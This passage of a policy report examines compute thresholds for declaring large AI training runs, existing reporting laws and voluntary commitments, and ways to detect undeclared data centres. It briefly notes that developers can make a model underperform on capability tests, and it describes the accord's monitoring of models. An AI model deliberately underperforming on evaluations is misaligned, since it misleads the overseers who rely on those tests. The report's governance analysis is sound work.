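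This rule would leave a gap in A and B's agreement. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes its parameters. Another company trains the model further with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The first company stayed below the threshold, and the second used less than a third of the original compute, so neither would have to report. Erben and colleagues would instead require notice when it becomes reasonably certain that the original training and the extension together will exceed the threshold. This closes the gap if the second company can find out how much compute the first one used. If the first company is in A and the second in B, the agreement also has to say which state makes the declaration. The simplest choice would be the state where the total crosses the threshold, since the other state may not know about the extension.

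### When a developer knows how large a run will be

Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a company could know that a run will cross a threshold. The timings are approximate, because developers publish little about how they plan. Suppose a company in State A is preparing a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Three to twelve months before the start, it plans its data centres and knows the most compute it could use, but not how much it will use. One to three months before the start, it designs the model and can put rough figures for parameters and data into the 6*ND* formula, though both may still change. Two to six weeks before the start, it trains smaller models to test the design and improve the estimate.

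A few days to two weeks before training starts, the company commits its chips to the run and fixes the final settings. On the first day, it can start measuring how fast the chips are working. It knows the total compute only when training ends, typically two to six months later.

The study recommends notification at the fourth point, when the company commits its resources. By then the company has a reliable estimate of the compute but has not yet used most of it. A report during infrastructure planning would give a regulator more notice, but the plan might change several times. A report after training would be accurate but too late to serve as a warning. The study is inconsistent about the exact timing, since its summary places the commitment "typically 3-4 weeks" before training, which would fall during the small-scale tests.

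Regulators are not the only reason to report a training run before it starts. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) argues that advance information can help governments and others prepare for a model and assess its risks. It suggests companies share the expected start and end dates, the expected compute, a description of the training data and a forecast of the model's capabilities. Companies could publish some of this and give the rest only to trusted parties such as their own government. The dates and the compute are the most useful items for B because they let it anticipate when a new model might appear.

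Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run begins. They must then notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the AI Act's threshold. The notice can therefore arrive after training has started. For example, a company could commit its chips on a Monday, start training on Thursday and send the notice eleven days later. A's regulator would then need time to pass the information to B. A and B's agreement promises an advance declaration, so it should require the company to report before training starts and set a deadline for A to inform B.

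A's president might also have promised B 30 days' notice, as in the declaration imagined earlier for the United Nations. Thirty days before training starts, the company would probably still be running small-scale tests. It could give a range, such as 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and confirm the figure when it commits the chips. Erben and colleagues also want a fuller report when training ends and another when the model is final. These would let B compare the plan with the result and learn how reliable the early estimates are.

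Early reporting has drawbacks for the company. A rival that learns the planned dates can time its own release around them. If the company cancels or postpones the run, B might suspect that it has moved the work elsewhere. To reduce that suspicion, the agreement could let a company withdraw a notice with a short explanation, and call for an update whenever the expected compute changes by more than the margin of error.

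Some runs cross the threshold unexpectedly, for example when a company plans to use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then extends training because the model is still improving. The Commission asks developers whose estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life. For runs that are extended past the threshold, A and B could require a report as soon as the company decides to extend training.

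### Whether compute is still a useful proxy

Even an accurate count may not identify the models that matter most. Sara Hooker argues that the link between compute and capability is becoming less predictable, because smaller models often outperform larger ones. According to Erben and colleagues, she also objects that the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP have no clear scientific justification, and that a count of training compute does not account for better data and training methods.

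The link between compute and capability is strongest for pre-training. Across 231 language models, those with more training compute were generally better at predicting text. Compute is also of some use in predicting average scores across many tests, but much less so for any single task. Later training can improve particular skills with very little compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, a small model's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 per cent after specialised training that took about 2 per cent of its original compute. The model had 1.3 billion parameters.

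Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how training compute has become a weaker proxy for a model's capabilities. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Developers now rely heavily on synthetic data, reward models, reinforcement learning for reasoning, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI has also estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for the less capable GPT-4.5, released that February. It attributed this largely to OpenAI putting more effort into post-training a smaller model, and expected the decline to be temporary.

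Better counting rules can solve part of this problem. If a developer spends a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, including it makes the total a better guide to the model's capability. But no counting rule can help when a developer gets more out of each operation, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5. A complete count for the two models would still show more compute for the weaker one. Counting rules also can't help when a finished model answers better because its operator lets it compute for longer on each question. Erben and colleagues leave this inference compute out of the threshold because it depends on how others use the model.

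They accept several of Hooker's points but think thresholds can still work. Their main reply is that the AI Act lets the Commission place a model in the "systemic risk" category even if it used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold therefore only has to catch the largest runs, and the Commission can deal individually with smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. A and B lack this safeguard because neither can designate a model in the other's territory, and their joint secretariat may not exist yet. A capable model that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not have to be declared unless they added another trigger, such as a dangerous result in a safety test.

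Another reply is that the alternatives are worse before training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric because developers can measure it early and outsiders can check it. Capability tests measure what a government cares about, but nobody can run them before the model exists, and developers can train or prompt a model to perform badly on them. Training cost is easier for politicians to understand, but the price of compute falls every year, and companies could disagree about whether to include salaries and experiments. By one estimate, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, so a cost threshold would mostly be a less precise measure of compute.

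This reply is convincing for a duty to give notice. In the pair that Epoch AI compared, a foreign government notified of GPT-4.5's training would still have learned that OpenAI was about to invest heavily in a new model. It would have been wrong, though, to conclude that the model trained with more compute was the more capable one. Heim and Koessler see the threshold only as an initial filter and want regulators to add other metrics to their reviews over time. A threshold that prohibited training would need a much closer link between compute and danger than one that only requires a report.

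Erben and colleagues' defence is weakest on developers who reuse an existing model and improve it with little additional compute. They recognise that compute thresholds would become ineffective if this were the normal way to advance, but write that "current evidence shows no signs of this occurring". GPT-5 is at least a partial sign, although one case does not establish a trend. Several years of large gains without larger training runs would be more worrying.

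### Keeping the threshold up to date

Better algorithms can make a fixed threshold outdated quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that every nine months, improvements in language model algorithms had the same effect as doubling the training compute. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train when A and B sign would take about 6 × 10²⁴ three years later. A and B would have to lower the threshold to a sixteenth of the original to keep covering models with the same abilities.

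Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that pace continued and the largest run at signature used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run three years later would use between 3 × 10²⁸ and 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A threshold that stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP would then cover many routine projects, and A and B would have to raise it to limit reporting to the most advanced models.

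They therefore have to choose between tracking a level of capability and tracking the largest runs. Erben and colleagues prefer to track the largest runs, with a threshold that captures the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended raising the AI Act's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, partly because a regulator can examine only so many models. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 were extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007. Another reason to let older levels drop out of the rule is that society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous. Tracking the largest runs also suits A and B better, because they want to avoid surprise. However, a model with the abilities they worried about when they signed could later appear without being declared.

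A formula could tie the threshold to the largest runs, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known run. If that run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. A formula needs no new negotiation, but it makes planning harder for developers and doesn't account for improvements in algorithms. A company in A could also publicise an enormous run to raise the threshold and avoid reporting its smaller runs.

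Regular reviews are the main alternative. Erben and colleagues recommend two a year in their study's summary, but in a later chapter they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. With reviews every six months, they would set each threshold to allow for training compute to roughly double before the next review. They would also publish the likely range of future thresholds, so that a change does not surprise a developer during a training run.

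For A and B, the threshold's legal form matters as much as its number. If the threshold is in the main text of the agreement, changing it may require an amendment that both legislatures have to approve, possibly before they have ratified the original. A and B could instead put it in an annex that the two governments can change jointly, and limit how far it may move in a single review. If the governments can't agree on a new threshold during a review, the old one should stay in place. It might produce too many reports, but the duty to declare would continue.

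## What AI developers have reported so far, and under which rules

Since 2023, AI companies have promised several governments that they will report on their most advanced models, and the European Union and three American states have made some reports compulsory. Several of these rules contain a compute threshold, but not all of those require developers to disclose how much compute they used. In California and New York, the threshold only determines which developers must do other things, such as publish a safety plan. The EU's AI Act does require developers to record their compute use and give regulators the figure.

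### The first American promises and the 2023 order

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more joined that September. All of them promised to have experts probe new models for weaknesses before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to publish a report on the capabilities and limits of each significant new model. The commitments applied to models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, but they set no compute threshold and did not cover compute figures. The companies meant them to last until regulation dealt with substantially the same issues. That has not happened at the federal level, where there was still no comprehensive AI law in December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*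 (Keith, 2026).

Three months after the first commitments, Executive Order 14110 made reporting mandatory. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the order as the first real example of a compute threshold. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. A company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training activities, its security measures, who held the model's parameters and how the model had performed in safety tests. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations.

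The order also required anyone who acquired, built or owned a computing cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s to report its location and computing power. That speed corresponds to about 100,000 chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. At 40 per cent of that speed, such a cluster would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. A company that did the same run on 29,000 of these chips in 100 days would have to report the run but not the cluster.

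The order required companies to report the computing power of each large cluster, but did not explicitly require them to report the total compute used in a training run. A report would at least have shown that the company expected a training run to exceed 10²⁶ operations. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun to require these reports. The government did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how useful they were.

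In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to report every quarter any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds that was under way or planned for the next six months, and to answer the bureau's follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. A notice six months ahead could only have been rough, but it would have given the government plenty of warning.

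The bureau never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, notes that he also told senior officials to end the measures his predecessor had adopted to regulate advanced models. The scheme lasted less than 15 months and was the closest American one to what A and B want, because it covered planned runs and the hardware to carry them out.

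### Promises made in Seoul, to the OECD and in Brussels

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework explains how a company tests for severe risks, which risks it considers intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and four more companies signed later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, all of them signatories.

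The Seoul commitments contain no compute threshold and no promise to disclose compute. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, although they should share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. A company can still use compute internally as part of its safety framework. In its first such framework, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to repeat its safety tests whenever a model's effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms, had grown fourfold, but it did not promise to publish the amounts.

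In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework for it in February 2025. Companies answer a standard questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and transparency, but they do not have to give a compute figure. The OECD publishes the answers online without checking them. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, took part in the first round in April 2025.

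More than 100 companies signed the EU's AI Pact in September 2024. They pledged to prepare for the AI Act before most of its duties applied, for example by identifying which of their systems the Act would treat as high-risk and by training their staff. The core pledges did not cover training compute. The Pact resembles provisional application, except that the pledges were not binding and the Act had already passed.

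### The European Union's AI Act

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Such a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can rebut this presumption. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that the Commission's AI Office can then release the company from these safety duties.

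Under a separate duty, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources used in training, such as the number of floating-point operations, and give it to the AI Office on request. This duty also applies below 10²⁵ FLOP, but it exempts many open-source models. A notification must also include information showing that the model meets the condition for systemic risk, which for a model covered by the compute threshold would normally mean an estimate of its compute.

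Regulators must keep confidential material in these documents confidential. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the compute used to train each one. If State A were an EU member, State B might learn from the list that a company in A had such a model, but it could not tell whether training had taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or 2 × 10²⁷. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the secret training run by A's defence ministry would not appear on the list.

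A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. Its standard model documentation form has an entry for training compute. Its safety chapter sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to record compute. Kodama and Chen explain that a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way and may receive more requests for information.

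### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state's first attempt to regulate large training runs, in September 2024. SB 53, a narrower law by the same state senator, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also made revenue, instead of compute, the test for which developers have the heaviest duties.

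Both laws apply to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. "Large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework, and every three months send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

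Neither law requires developers to disclose their compute. Under the text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, a developer releasing a new frontier model must publish details including the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must file a disclosure statement with the state as well, covering their names, offices, owners and contacts.

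Suppose a large developer in New York starts a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The law covers the company from the first day because it includes developers that intend to use that much compute. But the company does not have to announce the run, and it can wait until the day of release to publish its first report on the model. If only its own staff use the model, it never has to publish a report, because the duty applies only when a third party gets access. The state would then receive at most a confidential summary of a risk assessment. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter, so an assessment from early January might not reach the state until the end of April.

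New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements. A company's presence on the list will suggest that it has trained, or begun training, at least one model using more than 10²⁶ operations, but the list won't identify the model. Readers may also have trouble telling from reports on individual models which ones the law covers. Developers can include the required information in the longer documents they already publish about their models, and they may publish similar documents for models below the threshold.

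Developers work out for themselves whether they are covered. National Law Review advises them to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, which they don't have to file. California's legislature seems to have recognized that working out coverage can be difficult. It requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. Among other things, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered and whether the developer can know this before training begins.

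California's and New York's definitions also differ from the EU's. Both count the original training run and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but neither definition refers to the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the Commission generally counts if the data is private. A model could therefore exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the Commission's count but not by California's.

New York could start collecting compute figures more easily than any other state. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT, the office within the state's financial regulator that administers the act, consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws. Fines for large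 developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois law's requirements as similar to California's, with independent audits of safety compliance added. Neither The Paypers nor Infobae mentions a duty to disclose compute. An auditor could still be useful to A and B, because someone outside the company would be checking its records.

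Congress could still override these state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws remain in force. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Trump administration has also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, however, that no federal attempt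 to override state AI laws has so far been a statute.

### The voluntary federal schemes of 2026

After revoking the Biden order, the Trump administration returned to voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an order under which the government can examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers can choose whether to take part, according to Newsday. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework for these reviews. Unless the government publishes it, the public cannot know whether participants must report their training compute.

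The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The companies that signed it are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the document, which sets out four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the whole arrangement. The quoted commitments include no compute threshold, compute figure or regular report to the government.

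*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former member of the US government's foreign investment committee is more critical, observing that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" have these controls and that the 2023 commitments were more detailed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. In December, the companies accepted dates for hiring auditors, which makes the promise easier to check, but they still do not have to publish the auditors' findings.

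The table shows what each set of rules would require of a large American developer that trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and releases it in Europe, California and New York.

| Rules | Notice of the training run | Compute figure |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal rule of 2024 (never final) | To the Commerce Department, up to six months ahead | Only that the run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, unless the department asks for more |
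| EU AI Act | To the Commission, within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, to regulators and usually in confidence |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None | None |
| White House Accord | None | None |

If this developer were in State A, only the notices in the first two rows would give A's partners in the agreement anything close to advance warning, and only if the receiving authority passed them on.

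### What developers publish about their compute

Leading developers used to publish compute figures in their research papers. OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020, and Google reported about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for PaLM in 2022. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's training compute, size and hardware, citing competition and safety. Four months later, OpenAI joined the White House commitments, which did not require it to resume publishing compute figures.

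Companies that release their models' parameters have tended to publish more. The calculations in the previous section rely on Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6*ND* formula. It also reported the chip-hours, so outsiders can compare the two methods of estimating compute. Erben and colleagues wrote in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025) that, among companies with recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. They had to base much of their advice on informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

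The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the most systematic survey of what developers disclose, scores companies out of 100 on questions about their data, compute, models and the effects of their use. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 40, partly because the researchers had changed the questions and the group of companies. Within the 2025 results, training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least, along with training data and the effects of their models after release.

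Epoch AI fills many of the gaps, including those for GPT-4 and Grok 4, with its own estimates and labels each by how confident it is. The estimates it is most confident in may be off by a factor of about three, and the most speculative by a factor of about 30. If an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so State B could not use the estimate to show that a company in State A had crossed the two states' threshold.

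No developer appears to have published a training compute figure for a closed frontier model (one whose parameters the developer keeps private) released in 2026. Well-founded outside estimates are also hard to find, because developers of closed models seldom publish enough information for either of the two counting methods, and guessing from a model's abilities is unreliable, as the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 shows. Developers may already have given the Commission figures for some of the 2026 models under the AI Act, but the public cannot see them.

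### Whether the promises led to the laws

In the findings at the start of the amended RAISE Act, New York's legislature said that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them provided consistent and sufficient information. It therefore concluded that disclosure had to be compulsory. California and New York made the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul a legal duty, and the reports that developers were already publishing with their models now count towards compliance. Because both kinds of document already existed, companies could hardly claim that they were impossible to produce.

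The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from Executive Order 14110, which was binding. After the order ended, the threshold reappeared in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. It was also in a Utah bill, HB 286, which failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The state laws did not keep the order's requirement to tell the government about planned training.

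The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the first White House commitments, and the Pact and the Code exist because of the Act. The EU also required developers to document their compute when many of the leading ones had stopped publishing it. A binding rule therefore does not depend on a widespread voluntary practice.

The federal government accepted promises in 2023, then issued a binding order, later revoked it, and accepted new promises in a 2026 accord. The accord says that it "may make sense to codify" its steps into law over time, which leaves open whether anyone will. Supporters of binding rules could read that sentence as a first step, while opponents could cite the accord as a reason to wait.

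The American state laws mostly require what large developers were already doing. Lawmakers may have seen from this practice that the duties were workable, or they may have chosen duties that companies would not fight, as Downs and colleagues would expect. The history fits both explanations. Growing public concern about AI could also have produced both the promises and the laws. There would be clearer evidence that voluntary reporting prepares the way for law if a state required companies to disclose something burdensome that they had already disclosed voluntarily for some years. Training compute could have provided that evidence, but most leading developers stopped publishing their figures before any American state had a law on the subject.

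All of these laws bind companies, and none requires one government to send another a list of training runs. If State A were the United States, its federal government would have no general legal right to regular reports of training compute that it could pass to State B. The European Commission can ask how much compute was used to train an American model on the EU market, so it may have better official records of some American training runs than the US government does.

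## Finding the data centres where a large run could take place

No law now in force entitles State B to information about State A's training runs, so B may have to start by looking for the data centres where they could happen. A large run needs thousands of chips, which turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat that the site has to remove. B's chance of finding the site depends first on how big the site has to be.

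### How big a site has to be

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on chips like Nvidia's H100, which have a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed. The run takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. Finishing it in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the servers and networking, the run needs about 45 megawatts (MW). A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the same period needs about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 40 per cent to these power figures.

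Newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated that the data centre of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, had 1.112 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW, or 0.85 kW each. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* work out to about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent for an older site nearby, and those in its *Huawei Horinger* to about 2.1 kW for a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Chinese chips.

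Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which roughly double an H100's speed. With 8-bit numbers and Colossus 2's efficiency, the 10²⁶ run needs only about 16,000 H100-equivalents and 14 MW. If the company can spread the run over 180 days, it needs half as many chips and half as much power.

| Training compute | H100-type chips, 16-bit, 90 days | Newer chips, 8-bit, 90 days | Newer chips, 8-bit, 180 days |
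|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.5 MW | 1.4 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 45 MW | 14 MW | 7 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 450 MW | 140 MW | 70 MW |

These figures will keep falling. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the power record at ten months. If both trends continue, the power needed for a given run will halve about every two years. This estimate is rough because the two records do not always belong to the same site.

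The threshold therefore determines how hard B's search will be. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare three tasks in enforcing a compute agreement: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. They argue that as the threshold falls, the search for undeclared chips fails first. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, so there are far more buildings to rule out.

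### What satellites can see

A modern AI data centre looks like a warehouse with a lot of equipment around it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish it: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count and measure the fans, estimate how much heat the cooling can remove, and use that to estimate the power of the computing equipment, which they call IT power. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

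A power estimate based on cooling could in principle be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of it, and it expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had misidentified the type of cooling.

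If B estimates a site at 45 MW, the true figure is therefore probably between 32 and 63 MW. B still has to guess the chip type, number format and run length, which together change the answer by a factor of about six in the table above. Even if an image shows that a site is large enough for a 10²⁶ run, B needs other evidence to tell whether one took place.

Satellite images are better for following construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. The builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged that buildings were operating because images showed parked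 cars and coloured blurs on the cooling fans, which indicate that the fans were turning.

It is less clear how small a site satellites can find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Even at that size, it doubts that an analyst could always find a data centre without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. A government that can search its rival's whole territory with its own satellites may do better than a researcher buying single images for hundreds or thousands of dollars. But the public evidence supports the Federation's higher figure, and all three estimates for a 10²⁶ run in the table fall below it.

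Clouds can also block the view, and some buildings lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

Infrared images, which record heat, might help with these cases. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls them particularly promising because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres per pixel. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research, so the method's error rate is unknown.

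False alarms could overwhelm a search for small sites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B screens 10,000 industrial buildings, five of which are undeclared data centres. If its method catches 90 per cent of data centres and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other buildings, B would find four or five of the data centres but also flag about 200 other buildings. B would need more evidence to decide which flagged buildings justified an accusation.

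### Electricity and permits

Power lines can help identify large data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that public satellite images already show the transmission lines of aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a large data centre. According to the paper, it is unlikely that any large data centre now relies on buried lines. Power lines are probably a much weaker clue for a 14 MW site, since many ordinary factories use that much power.

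Permits can be more precise than images. American data centres usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the number and capacity of the generators, the owner and the building plans. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly below that. Permits describe plans, which may change. At Colossus 1, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025.

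Grid records can miss even a very large site. *Colossus 1 & 2*, from the commercial data firm Cleanview, reports that the two sites rely mainly on their own gas turbines and batteries, and that only Colossus 1 has grid power. Some of Colossus 2's turbines are across the state border in Mississippi, so a check of Tennessee permits alone would have missed them. Outside the United States, local authorities may not publish such documents at all. B could still look for turbines and fuel supplies, but only if it already knew the site existed.

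If B could measure a site's electricity use, it could estimate how many operations the site performed. Wasil and colleagues think this might reveal large violations, but that detecting smaller ones would require more precise methods. A site's power capacity is a poor substitute for this measurement, because AI data centres use only 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average. B also could not identify the work from its power use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a training run's power use can look like that of a climate simulation or another heavy computing job, and found no published study of how often detecting training from power use raises false alarms.

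### Money and chips

Large data centres also leave financial records. Epoch AI estimates that a site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, about two thirds of it for servers and networking. At that rate, the 45 MW site in the first estimate would cost about $1.7 billion and the 14 MW site about $530 million. A public company would find it hard to omit such spending from its accounts, although the smaller sum might not appear as a separate item.

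Company filings can also confirm estimates made from images. SpaceX owns the chips at Colossus 2 through SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Before selling shares to the public, it reported that the site's first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of computing power. Epoch AI had counted 121 chillers in an image from September 2025, enough to support about 200 MW. Because the two figures come from different kinds of evidence, their agreement makes each more credible. But government laboratories do not publish share prospectuses, and a developer that rents chips in an existing building leaves no construction record of its own.

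Chip sales may be a better place to start. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Even a classified government programme probably obtained its chips through a channel that left records.

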